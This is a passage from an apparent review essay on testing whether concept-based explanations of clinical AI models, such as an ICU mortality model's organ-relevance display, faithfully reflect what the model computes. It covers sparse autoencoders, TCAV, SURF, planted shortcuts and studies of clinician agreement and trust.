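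Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a small artificial network whose true features were known. Autoencoders learned features whose directions closely matched 22 of the true ones, but some of these learned features never became active when the true feature was present. This happened for two of the 22 in a well-trained autoencoder and 17 in a poorly trained one. Suppressing an inactive feature does nothing, but amplifying some of these features still had strong and specific effects. Finding no effect from suppression is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use a concept.

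### Names assigned after training

A feature's name can also be misleading. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that a public database described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart-valve replacements, so they generated new descriptions from clinical text.

Names may also not carry over from one autoencoder to another. Sainsbury and colleagues trained their autoencoder from three random starting points and found close matches for only 21% of the features at the layer they examined most. A hospital that retrained its autoencoder might get a largely different set of concepts for the same mortality model. SOFA concepts have an advantage because their names and training targets are fixed in advance.

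In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) reduced the naming problem by using the diagnosis codes that professional coders assign to hospital notes. They grouped the codes into 17 broad disease categories, such as circulatory and respiratory disease. For each category, they calculated the direction that separates its notes from those in other categories. They then added that direction to the activity of 11 language models while the models chose the category of a new note.

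In one model, this raised the average probability of the correct category from 37.6% to 44.5%. Changes of the same size in random directions raised it by about 2.4 points, so most of the 6.9-point gain was specific to the disease category. In the same model, changing the concept at an effective layer moved the answer more than ten times as much as changing it at other layers where the concept was about equally easy to detect.

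The ICU model's accurate organ forecasts likewise don't show how much its predictions depend on those forecasts. In two of the 11 language models, the correct disease direction worked no better than random ones. One of these results may be due to a poor autoencoder, since the researchers borrowed it from a related model.

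## How can the faithfulness test itself be checked?

A faithfulness test is informative only if wrong explanations fail it. Dropping concepts from the last layer of the ICU mortality model doesn't meet this standard for contributions, because they would rank the organs perfectly even in an untrained network. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes a measure of how well a test meets it, called diagnosticity:

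diagnosticity = P(the test ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

A faithfulness test can be checked on pairs of explanations where we already know which explanation is more faithful. A test that chose at random would score 0.5. Such pairs are hard to find, so researchers either build a dataset with a planted answer or deliberately spoil a good explanation.

### Concept activation vectors for health records

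Mincu, Loreaux and colleagues (2021), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, studied recurrent networks that make a new prediction every hour, as the ICU model does. They adapted an image method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which looks for a concept inside a finished network. It works as follows:

1. Collect patients who show the concept and similar patients who don't, and mark the hours in which it develops.
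2. Run the network on both groups and train a linear classifier to tell their internal activity, a, apart. The direction that separates them is the concept activation vector, v. If classifiers trained on shuffled labels do just as well, the method hasn't found the concept.
3. Measure how far the activity has moved along v over a fixed period, such as the past day. This shows whether the concept is present.
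4. Measure how steeply the prediction h rises along v, which is the slope ∇h(a) · v. This shows whether the concept influences the prediction.

The last two steps can disagree, because a network may represent a concept clearly without using it.

To check the method, Mincu and colleagues generated 10,000 time series, each with ten variables and 100 time steps. Each of two hidden concepts had a 50% chance of appearing, starting at a random time. When the first concept appeared, they added a wave to the noise in five variables and switched on the first label. For the second concept, they did the same with the other five variables and the second label.

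A three-layer LSTM predicted the labels with 95% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the 25 steps after a concept appeared recognized the two concepts in new series with 87–91% accuracy. The presence score was negative before a concept appeared and rose sharply when it did. Only the first concept had an influence clearly different from zero on the first label, and only the second concept did on the second label. A method that found both concepts influential for both labels would have failed this test.

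The test was easy, though, because the two concepts were independent and shared no variables, whereas kidneys and lungs often fail together. The published code can also generate overlapping concepts, which would better represent intensive care.

Planted answers have a more general weakness: they describe the data, not the network. A network could detect the first concept from two of its five variables and ignore the rest. An explanation that gave the other three no credit would be faithful, but it would lose marks if scored against all five. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) plants known shapes in time series and requires a faithful explanation to leave out a repeating cycle common to the whole dataset. Yet a model that read the timing of that cycle from its input would be using it. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*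 (2024) avoids this problem by using a transparent model, whose true explanation researchers can work out directly. It examines four tests, including the one by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that Kumar and colleagues later used on the ICU model.

### Four concepts in a kidney model

Mincu and colleagues also tried their method on a network that predicts acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within 48 hours. They used the records of 47,296 MIMIC-III patients and defined four concepts. NSAIDs, which are painkillers such as ibuprofen, can damage the kidneys.

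| Concept | Patients compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | With and without it | Found easily, and always raised the predicted risk |
| NSAIDs | Kidney injury with and without an NSAID beforehand | Harder to find, with a small influence |
| Antibiotics, as a sign of infection | Kidney injury with and without antibiotics beforehand | 61–65% accuracy, with some influence |
| Sex | Women and men before kidney injury | No better than chance |

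Only the first row has a known answer, and the other three are illustrations. The researchers deliberately made the first row's concept circular, because a network that predicts kidney injury should represent it. In the NSAID case, patients who hadn't taken the drug had similar presence scores shortly before their kidney injury, so the direction may partly represent approaching kidney injury rather than the drug.

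The researchers also warn that the result for sex doesn't prove that the network ignores it. The patients may have been too varied, or the hours may have been badly chosen. Another risk is that a user will keep adjusting the examples until the expected concept turns up.

Kumar and colleagues cite this work and point out that it measures a concept's influence only across many patients, while their relevance scores apply to individual patients. This is an advantage for a bedside display, but they report no comparable test of the relevance scores on data built to have a known correct answer.

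### Spoiling a perfect explanation

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, took the other route in a paper for the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR. (This is Shubham Kumar, not the Sayantan Kumar who built the ICU model.) They define faithfulness by asking whether someone could calculate the model's output from the explanation alone. The calculation is called a surrogate. If E(x) is the explanation for input x, s the surrogate, f the model and d a measure of distance, then

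unfaithfulness = average over x of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes this kind of definition from ones based on changing the input and observing the output, such as comprehensiveness.

The surrogate has to be simple because it represents what a person would do in their head when reading the explanation. It should also use everything the explanation shows, and the error should cover all possible outputs. Kumar and Ahuja therefore propose Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which multiplies each concept value by its importance and adds the results. One of its two error measures compares scores before they become probabilities. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a model gives three classes 70%, 20% and 10%, and the surrogate gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

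They checked SURF and two older measures on an image classifier, using three explanations. The first was a perfect explanation that copied the classifier's last layer, with the direction of each class's weights as its concept and the length as its importance. The second replaced the importances with random numbers, and the third replaced the concepts as well. The first three rows of the table show how often the surrogate picked the same class as the classifier.

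| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Eval | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| C-SHAP-Eval | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, error in probabilities | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE-Eval can't detect wrong importances because its surrogate never uses them. The surrogate rebuilds the classifier's internal activity from the concepts, then applies the classifier's original last layer to the result. C-SHAP-Eval trains a new network with about a million parameters to rebuild that activity. Random concepts probably preserve enough information about the image for such a network to recover the right class, in which case the score reflects the network's ability rather than the quality of the explanation. It is unclear why C-SHAP-Eval did so badly on the perfect explanation. A version of it trained with a different loss agreed with the classifier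 about 6% of the time in all three settings.

SURF passes, although the second setting is harsher than it sounds. The random importances lay between 0 and 1, and the score for the correct class was off by 83% on average, which suggests that the random importances were typically about a sixth of the true values. Much of the 0.862 error may therefore come from shrinking all the scores, which flattens the probabilities, rather than from giving the classes the wrong relative importance. Shuffling the true importances between classes would separate these two effects.

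### No tested method was faithful

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that find concepts in trained image models. On object classification, the probability error ranged from 0.195 for a sparse autoencoder to 0.932 for CDISCO. Several methods picked the right class over 99% of the time but still got the other probabilities badly wrong. On age estimation from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the model's estimates by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

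There is no agreed error threshold below which an explanation counts as faithful, so the verdict is clearer for CDISCO than for the sparse autoencoder. Some of the methods also calculate importance as a sensitivity or a Shapley value, neither of which is meant to be multiplied by the concept value. SURF does multiply them, so it penalizes these methods for the difference between a weight and a contribution. One defence of SURF is that people who see a concept value next to an importance score may well multiply them too.

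The study covers only images and only the last layer of each model. SURF in its present form can't handle earlier layers because the path from them to the output isn't linear.

### Randomizing the model

One can also keep the explanation method the same and alter the network. Sarpong and Commey describe two such checks. One replaces a trained model's weights with random ones, and the other retrains the model on shuffled outcomes. If the explanations hardly change, they can't depend on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey consider these checks necessary but not sufficient.

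Sparse autoencoders have done poorly on related checks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in artificial network activity. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activity. The fourth recovered 43%. On a real language model, autoencoders with parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the partly fixed autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

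*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from language models with random weights could score nearly as high on interpretability as features from trained models. A feature with a sensible medical name is therefore weak evidence that a mortality model learned the concept.

### What defenders of deletion tests can answer

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use even for comparison. Setting a concept to zero may remove only part of it or disturb other concepts, and the altered activity may be unlike any that real inputs produce. Someone could also train a model to ignore a feature on unrealistic inputs but use it on real ones, so that explanations based on the unrealistic inputs would miss it.

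These are good reasons for caution, but Kumar and Ahuja didn't run a deletion test in their three settings, so they haven't shown that one would fail. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), the study that introduced diagnosticity found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were better than other tests at telling random explanations from real ones. Comparison with a random ranking can also show that a method is weak. In one table from Yeo and colleagues, TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for time series, has an AOPC of 0.003, barely above the 0.002 for random removal.

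A faithfulness test should do more than rate good explanations above random ones. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) apply a stricter check by degrading good explanations by different amounts and seeing whether a test ranks them in the right order. They report that plain deletion sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched a known answer, which supports Kumar and Ahuja. To address this, they train the model a little further on records with random gaps, then never remove more during the test than they did in that training.

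A day of hourly data for the ICU model has 87 × 24 = 2,088 cells. If the extra training hid up to 10% of them, the test could remove at most 208. If an explanation highlighted 400 cells, the test would remove 208 of them at random and average the effect over many such draws. On images, text and time series, this test ranked the explanations more accurately than earlier tests did. Unlike ROAR, it needs only one extra round of training for all explanation methods, and the gaps can't reveal what an explanation selected. However, the test strictly applies to the further-trained model, not the original.

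When a researcher drops an organ from the last layer of the ICU model, the problem is that the result is known in advance, and neither of Kumar and Ahuja's objections matters much.

### Why the SOFA model would get a perfect score

SURF has the same problem with this model. With c and α from the ICU display,

surrogate score = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α₆c₆ = the model's score

The error is zero for every patient, before and after the sigmoid. An offset wouldn't change this, because SURF adds any constant back before comparing the outputs. A surrogate that followed the different formula on the 2023 poster by Kumar and colleagues would also give zero error.

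This calculation doesn't depend on where c and α come from. The kidney value could reflect age, or all six relevance scores could rise with the frequency of blood tests, and the error would still be zero. A perfect SURF score is therefore no evidence against leakage through c or encoding through α. It also doesn't show which organ matters more, because both sets of relevance scores in the earlier exchange between circulation and kidneys would get a perfect score.

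The test is less informative here than for an image classifier because SURF normally uses a fixed importance for each concept, while α changes from patient to patient. When the weights can vary this freely, even an absurd display would pass, such as one that gives every patient a "kidney" value of 1 and uses the model's entire score as the relevance score.

SURF would still detect a display that showed the wrong numbers. Suppose a software error swapped the circulation and clotting relevance scores for the man in shock. The surrogate would then calculate a risk of 43% instead of 52%. So a test can reject corrupted explanations, as SURF does, without revealing anything about a particular model beyond its arithmetic.

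In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) describe a check that leaky concept values can fail. They train two concept models separately, then have each use the other's concept values. On bird photographs with full concept labels, the swap lowered accuracy by less than one point. On an artificial task with weak concept training, the models were almost perfectly accurate before the swap but fell to chance after it, evidently because each had learned its own way of encoding information in the concept values.

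For the ICU model, a researcher could combine the relevance scores from one training run with the organ forecasts from another. A large loss of accuracy would suggest that the forecasts carry such a code. The swap wouldn't expose encoding in α, though. If both sets of forecasts stay close to the SOFA scores, the first run's relevance scores will still raise the total for the same patients.

Training on meaningless concepts is another useful control. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) notes that models built on random words still predict much better than chance. One could shuffle the SOFA targets between patients and retrain the model. If the new model predicted death almost as well, the relevance network could achieve most of the accuracy without meaningful organ values. The original model's accuracy would then no longer be a reason to trust the organ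 names, though this wouldn't prove that the original model works the same way.

### A planted shortcut for a mortality model

The most direct check is to make a model depend on something that isn't among the concepts, and then look at its relevance scores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to other X-rays, and counted the model as relying on it if over 85% of the predictions changed to "before puberty". In a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

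TCAV detected the tag when the researchers tested a concept for it. When they tested only the ordinary clinical concepts, they couldn't tell the two models' scores apart. Methods that score pixels often highlighted the tag in models that didn't use it. In a study with 200 participants, only those who used TCAV and were told what to look for reliably rejected a defective model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that such explanations do contain a significant amount of information about unknown shortcuts, even if people struggle to find it. A test of the ICU model should therefore check separately whether the relevance scores change and whether a doctor could tell why.

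The shortcut could be a made-up static variable, the brand of the bedside monitor. Brand B goes to half of the patients who die in intensive care and a fifth of everyone else. The steps would be:

1. Train several models on these data, and several more on data where the brand is random.
2. Take patients the models haven't seen, change only the brand, and rerun the whole network. The score should change clearly in the first group of models and hardly at all in the second.
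3. Compare the organ forecasts and relevance scores before and after the change.
4. Show people the displays without mentioning the brand, and ask which models they would trust.

Because either brand can occur with any illness, changing it doesn't create an off-manifold record. As before, the change in score divides between the two routes, and using averages over the two runs makes the division exact:

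change in score = Σ (average α) × (change in c) + Σ (average c) × (change in α)

A model that made full use of the brand would multiply the predicted odds of death by about 3.5 for brand B. The factor is below 4 because the earlier hours of patients who later die count as negative. To produce this increase, the score must rise by about 1.27. The training loss keeps the organ forecasts close to the SOFA scores, so most of the rise would probably come through α. The concept values for the man in shock add up to 2.80. If all his relevance scores were 0.45 with brand A and 0.90 with brand B, his predicted risk would go from 32% to 63% with identical organ forecasts. The display would show every organ mattering twice as much, and a doctor would have no reason to suspect that the monitor caused the change.

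The effect should be much smaller in healthier patients. If the six concept values add up to only 0.30, moving every α from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by 1.35. Step 2 should report results by severity of illness, because an average over mostly stable patients could hide a strong dependence in the sickest ones. A threshold like the 85% for X-rays would also be unsuitable, since a large rise in risk may not change which outcome is more likely.

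Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. Adding a seventh concept for the brand would show whether the relevance scores can reveal the shortcut when a concept represents it. Running Integrated Gradients on the same models would show whether a post-hoc method can find the shortcut without that concept, since it gives the brand its own score. That score should be close to zero in the models trained with random brands.

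Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, offer a way to run similar experiments on synthetic data, where researchers can choose the concepts and control label quality. Real shortcuts, such as a comfort-care order, are harder to study than an invented monitor brand. A comfort-care order accompanies organ failure, so changing the order alone would produce an unusual record. A display that failed to reveal the brand would probably miss the order too, and even one that revealed the brand might miss the order.

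## What does agreement with clinicians show?

Agreement with clinicians measures whether an explanation is plausible, because clinicians judge it against the patient and can't see what the model used. A doctor who names the kidneys and lungs as the main threats to a patient's life would give the same answer whichever mortality model the hospital had installed. Agreement bears on faithfulness only if the model uses roughly the same evidence as doctors do, and people often want an explanation because they don't know whether it does.

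### Four combinations of model and explanation

The hypothetical 70-year-old woman from the first section has failing kidneys. Suppose one model's prediction depends mainly on her kidney results and another's depends mainly on how often staff order blood tests.

| The model responds to | Explanation | What it names first | What a clinician would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney results | Faithful | Kidneys | This makes sense |
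| Kidney results | Unfaithful | Liver | This is wrong, so I don't trust the model |
| Frequency of blood tests | Faithful | Frequency of blood tests | This is absurd, so I don't trust the model |
| Frequency of blood tests | Unfaithful | Kidneys | This makes sense |

The clinician accepts one faithful explanation and one unfaithful one. How strongly acceptance indicates faithfulness depends on how common sound models are. Suppose 90% of models are sound, and half of explanations are faithful for both sound and unsound models. Then 45% of cases fall in the first row and 5% in the last, so 90% of the accepted explanations are faithful. If only half of the models are sound, the first and last rows are equally common, and acceptance gives no information about faithfulness.

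Even this is optimistic, because an unfaithful explanation of a sound model can look right. It might cite the woman's lungs, which are also in poor condition. If clinicians accepted every unfaithful explanation, even with 90% of models sound, only 47% of accepted explanations would be faithful, compared with 50% of all explanations.

A further problem is that the ICU mortality model's display can show only six organ systems. The case in the third row therefore can't occur, and the doctor never sees anything absurd to object to.

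### Checking relevance scores against discharge diagnoses

Kumar and colleagues first released the ICU model in 2021 under the title *Self-explaining Neural Network with Plausible Explanations*. In that version, they checked the relevance scores against the patients' discharge diagnoses, which record what the hospital concluded by the end of the stay. The November 2022 version omits this check. On their 2023 poster, they call the explanations interpretable for clinicians but list no test with clinicians.

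Relevance scores could match the diagnoses without showing what the model uses. Suppose the kidneys had the highest relevance score in 80 of 100 patients who died with a diagnosis of acute kidney failure. Doctors diagnose acute kidney failure largely from creatinine and urine output, and SOFA scores the kidneys from the same two measurements, so ranking the organs by concept value alone might match the diagnoses just as well. The model also receives admission diagnoses and chronic illnesses as inputs, so some of the agreement could come from information that was already in the record when the patient arrived.

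The comparison is harder because a discharge diagnosis covers the whole stay, while the model produces new relevance scores every hour. If a patient's kidneys fail on the fifth day, a high kidney score on the first day would count as a match even though the kidneys were still healthy.

A more basic objection is that a patient's diagnoses are the same whichever model is tested. The earlier exchange between circulation and kidneys produced two networks with identical predictions but opposite rankings of those organs. If a patient had been diagnosed with kidney failure, the network that ranks the kidneys higher would look more faithful than the other, although it is not. A mismatch between the scores and the diagnosis is also hard to interpret, because a model could use falling consciousness to correctly predict the death of a patient whose main diagnosis was kidney failure.

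Controls would make this check more useful. A researcher could compare the match for α with the matches for c alone and for a model retrained on shuffled outcomes. If α did clearly better than both, learning to predict deaths would have moved the relevance scores towards the diagnosed organs. That would show something about what the model learned, but not how its prediction changes when an organ recovers.

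### What 32 clinicians preferred

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 people working in American healthcare to compare four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death in hospital from the free-text admission notes in MIMIC-III. About 78% of the participants were nurses or nurse practitioners, and only three were doctors. Half had at least ten years of clinical experience.

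| Explanation | How the researchers produced it | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | GPT-4, a separate language model, read the note and the prediction and gave the top three reasons for and against it | 15 |
| LIME | The display highlighted the words with the highest LIME scores | 12 |
| Similar patients | A search found three past patients with the outcome that the model predicted | At most 5 |
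| Attention | The display highlighted the 30% of words with the highest attention weights | 0 |

Hou and Wang also report that similar patients ranked 4 out of 4 on average for use in real clinical settings. This is hard to reconcile with anyone ranking them first, unless the participants answered a separate question about clinical use.

Participants didn't favour explanations with more access to the model. Their favourite came from a system with no access to the mortality model's workings, and their least favourite, attention, came from inside the model. Attention wasn't necessarily the most faithful of the four, since a word can receive a lot of attention without affecting the output much. Participants nevertheless read the explanations as accounts of what the model had done. One was pleased that the model had treated the patient's age as influential.

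Twenty-one participants complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome, and some objected to highlighted words such as "of" and "with". A developer who only wanted approval would drop the method, but one who wanted to learn about the model would delete those words from the notes and rerun it. If the predictions changed, the model would be relying on words that seem irrelevant to the outcome, and if they didn't, the highlights were misleading.

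The survey gave participants little chance to catch a bad explanation. Each person saw one example of each method, and Hou and Wang had checked beforehand that the examples contained nothing obviously wrong or irrelevant. This was reasonable for comparing formats, but it means the ratings apply to explanations that had already passed a plausibility check.

Clinicians can also rate explanations highly when the model isn't especially accurate. This model's predictions were correct 87.9% of the time (its micro-F1, which equals accuracy in a two-outcome task). Predicting survival for every patient would have been correct slightly more often, since 89.6% of the test patients survived, but it would have identified none of the patients who died.

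### Concepts built from a clinician's definitions

Clinicians can also help to construct an explanation. *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) presents CLEF, a method for explaining any trained model. The data came from 34,212 people who had taken a treadmill stress test in Detroit, 11.5% of whom died within ten years. These people were not intensive care patients, but the method would also apply in intensive care.

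To explain one patient's prediction, CLEF does the following:

1. It samples 1,000 other patients, gives more weight to those who resemble this one, and records the model's prediction for each.
2. A clinician names one feature for each concept, such as insulin use for diabetes.
3. The software proposes further features, and the clinician accepts or rejects them. It favours features that the clinician is likely to accept and that help to reproduce the model's predictions.
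4. A small decision tree or a weighted sum then predicts the model's output from the concepts alone.

The result might be that a patient is at high risk because of hypertension, obesity and abnormal blood fats, and that the prediction would change to low risk if the blood fats were normal.

This design separates the two goals by having the clinician judge whether insulin belongs under diabetes and using the model's predictions to determine how much diabetes matters. In the evaluation, the decision tree reproduced 88% of the predictions of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), compared with 77% for an approach that learned concepts from labelled patients. These percentages measure faithfulness, although a surrogate can reproduce a model's predictions for different reasons.

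However, no clinician gave live feedback. Al-Mallah, a cardiologist by affiliation and one of the two authors, listed the features for each of the five concepts, and a simulated user accepted every proposal that was on the list. CLEF's concept values then matched the listed definitions 98% of the time, compared with 85% for the other approach. Much of this agreement is to be expected, because CLEF's feedback came from the same list that the researchers used to score it.

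Elshawi and Al-Mallah also tested CLEF on a simple model that used at most ten known features. The top three concepts recovered 93% of these features on average, against 89% for the other approach. This is less demanding than it sounds, because three learned concepts can list up to 24 features, eight each, and listing features that the model ignores doesn't lower recall. None of the five concepts includes age, which must be one of the best predictors of death over ten years, so CLEF has the same gap here as the SOFA display.

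In a final experiment, they altered the data so that diabetes and its treatment predicted a low risk of death. They then asked postgraduate students with basic medical knowledge to compare displays of the altered and unaltered models. All 25 students who gave valid answers found the bias using CLEF, compared with 80% using a display of raw features. This shows that a plausibility check can reveal a shortcut when the shortcut has its own concept and contradicts medical knowledge. The invented monitor brand from the previous section has no concept, so the same students would probably have missed it.

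### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a much larger experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose real cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, participants were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on.

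| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This isn't good evidence that heatmaps help, although a useful benefit remains possible.

This case matches the third row of the table at the start of the section, where the model uses a shortcut and the explanation reveals it. Some heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of age with no bearing on pneumonia. Clinicians should have objected, but many followed the model anyway. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased. A heatmap over a bone is also an indirect way to show that the model is using age, and a sentence saying so might have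 worked better.

If clinicians often fail to object when the explanation is accurate and the model is faulty, their silence is weak evidence that the explanation is accurate or that the model is sound. They may not have looked at the explanation. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions* summarizes an experiment in which British clinicians decided whether to switch patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They seldom used the available explanations but still disregarded many incorrect recommendations, presumably because they compared the advice with their own view of the patient.

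Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used a design that can separate these possibilities. They tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive care doctors in a hospital simulation suite. The doctors made a prescribing decision, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four types of explanation, and decided again. The first decision records what the doctor thought before seeing any advice, and the eye tracking shows whether the doctor looked at the explanation. A study of agreement with relevance scores could use the same order, because doctors who rank the organs only after seeing the display may just repeat it.

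Another option is to give clinicians explanations that are known to be false. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in 10 cases by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature. The doctors didn't know the explanations were false. If false explanations improve doctors' dosing and confidence as much as real ones, the improvement can't come from the content of the explanations.

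However, experts first checked the shuffled explanations to make sure that none matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. The experiment can therefore detect whether clinicians trust obviously wrong explanations, but not whether they trust believable false ones. A harder test for the ICU model would use explanations that name organs that are failing but contribute little to the prediction. Clinicians would have no medical reason to reject these explanations.

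Better decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful either. An explanation that persuades people to follow the model will improve their accuracy when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong. If a trial only includes an accurate model, researchers can't tell whether the explanations helped people judge the predictions or just persuaded them to agree. Digital Health Insights reports on skin-lesion research with primary care doctors and laypeople, which suggests that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations. Even with accurate models, the benefit can be small. In one experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not statistically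 significant.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is top-k overlap, which counts how many of the k organs that a clinician picks are also among the display's top k. With only six organs, chance alone produces a lot of overlap. If the display picks at random,

P(at least one shared organ) = 1 − C(6 − k, k) / C(6, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k organs from n. For two picks each, there are 15 possible pairs, and 6 of them avoid both of the clinician's choices. The chance of sharing at least one is therefore 1 − 6/15, or 60%.

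| Organs picked by each | At least one shared | All shared | Average share of picks in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 50% |

A display that picked organs at random would thus have "agreed on at least one of three organs" with the doctor in 95% of patients.

Random picking is also too weak a comparison, because some organs fail more often than others. Suppose doctors name the lungs for 70% of patients, the circulation for 60%, and both for 40%. A display that showed the lungs and circulation for every patient would match the doctor on at least one organ 90% of the time, without using the patient's record. A useful study would report how often such a fixed answer agrees with doctors.

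Cohen's kappa partly corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose a doctor names the kidneys as a main reason in 30 of 100 patients, the display also shows them as a main reason in 30, and 15 patients are in both groups. The doctor and the display also agree that the kidneys aren't a main reason in 55 other patients, so they agree on 70 in total and p is 0.70. Agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so kappa is only 0.29, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

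Rank correlation uses the full order of the organs. It is very noisy for a single patient, since correlations between random rankings of six organs vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The choice of what to rank matters even more. Suppose a doctor ranks the organs of the man in shock, from most to least worrying, as lungs, circulation, kidneys, clotting, nervous system and liver. The table compares this order with the patient's numbers from the earlier example.

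| What the display ranks | Rank correlation with the doctor |
|---|---|
| Relevance score, α | 0.09 |
| Contribution, αc | 0.89 |
| Concept value, c | 0.93 |

The concept values c agree best because the doctor ranks organs by how badly they are failing, which is what c forecasts. High agreement could therefore come entirely from good organ forecasts. The low figure for α again comes mostly from the man's healthy liver.

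Clinicians also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement can be expected from a display. Suppose two doctors typically share 60% of their picks, and the display shares 55% with each of them. The display then agrees with the doctors nearly as much as they agree with each other. If chance agreement is 33%, the display achieves (55 − 33)/(60 − 33), or about 81%, of the possible improvement over chance. This limit is only approximate, because a display close to the average opinion can agree with individual doctors more than they agree with each other. If doctors agree only at chance level, as the four clinicians who judged TI-SAE did on some questions, there is no shared opinion for the display to match.

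It helps to ask clinicians about the prediction and its reasons separately. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, experts judged an Alzheimer's model on five cases that it had classified correctly. They accepted both the prediction and the reasons in 71% of responses. In 14%, they accepted the prediction but not the reasons, and these responses are the most worth following up. In the other 15%, they wrongly rejected the prediction. Counting all disagreement against the explanation would have included these diagnostic errors. Because the model was right in all five cases, the study can't show whether the experts would have accepted convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

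### What clinicians' review is good for

Researchers still need clinicians' opinions to decide what counts as a concept and whether its name fits. Someone without medical training might not have spotted the misleading feature names in the discharge-note study, such as "COPD exacerbation". Clinicians can also tell when an accurate explanation is useless for patient care, for example because it repeats a comfort-care order they wrote themselves.

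Clinicians' review can also make a display more usable. Participants in the survey by Hou and Wang asked for confidence levels, fewer abbreviations and references to treatment guidelines. One said that highlights save time in intensive care, but that written reasons are better when there is time to read them. Such preferences are good reasons to choose one format over another, as long as each conveys the same information about the model.

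Objections are more informative than approval because they give researchers something specific to test. If a doctor says that the liver can't be the main reason for a prediction, a researcher can replace the liver results with healthy values and rerun the whole network. If the predicted risk falls sharply, the doctor has found something odd about the model or the patient, but if it barely changes, the display overstated the liver's role. Approval rarely leads anyone to run this test, so researchers should also run it on a random sample of explanations that clinicians accept.

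Clinicians can help test faithfulness directly if researchers ask them about the model instead of the patient. A researcher could show them the display for the man in shock, tell them that his kidney results have returned to normal, and ask how far the predicted risk will fall. Someone who reads the display correctly would answer 8.7 percentage points, but rerunning the network in the earlier example gave a fall of 14.7 points. Because the answers are compared with the model's actual output, a believable explanation counts only if it helps people predict that output. A second group of clinicians should make the same predictions without seeing the relevance scores, since medical knowledge alone may get them quite close to the right answer.

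## Does a written explanation describe what the model computed?

The newest form of clinical explanation is a paragraph of text. A language model takes information about a patient and a prediction and writes an explanation such as "The risk is high mainly because the kidneys are failing." In Hou and Wang's study, more participants ranked written reasons first than any other format. The language model, or writer, is usually separate from the mortality model, so its text can be fluent and medically sound but wrong about why the mortality model made its prediction.

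### What the writer receives

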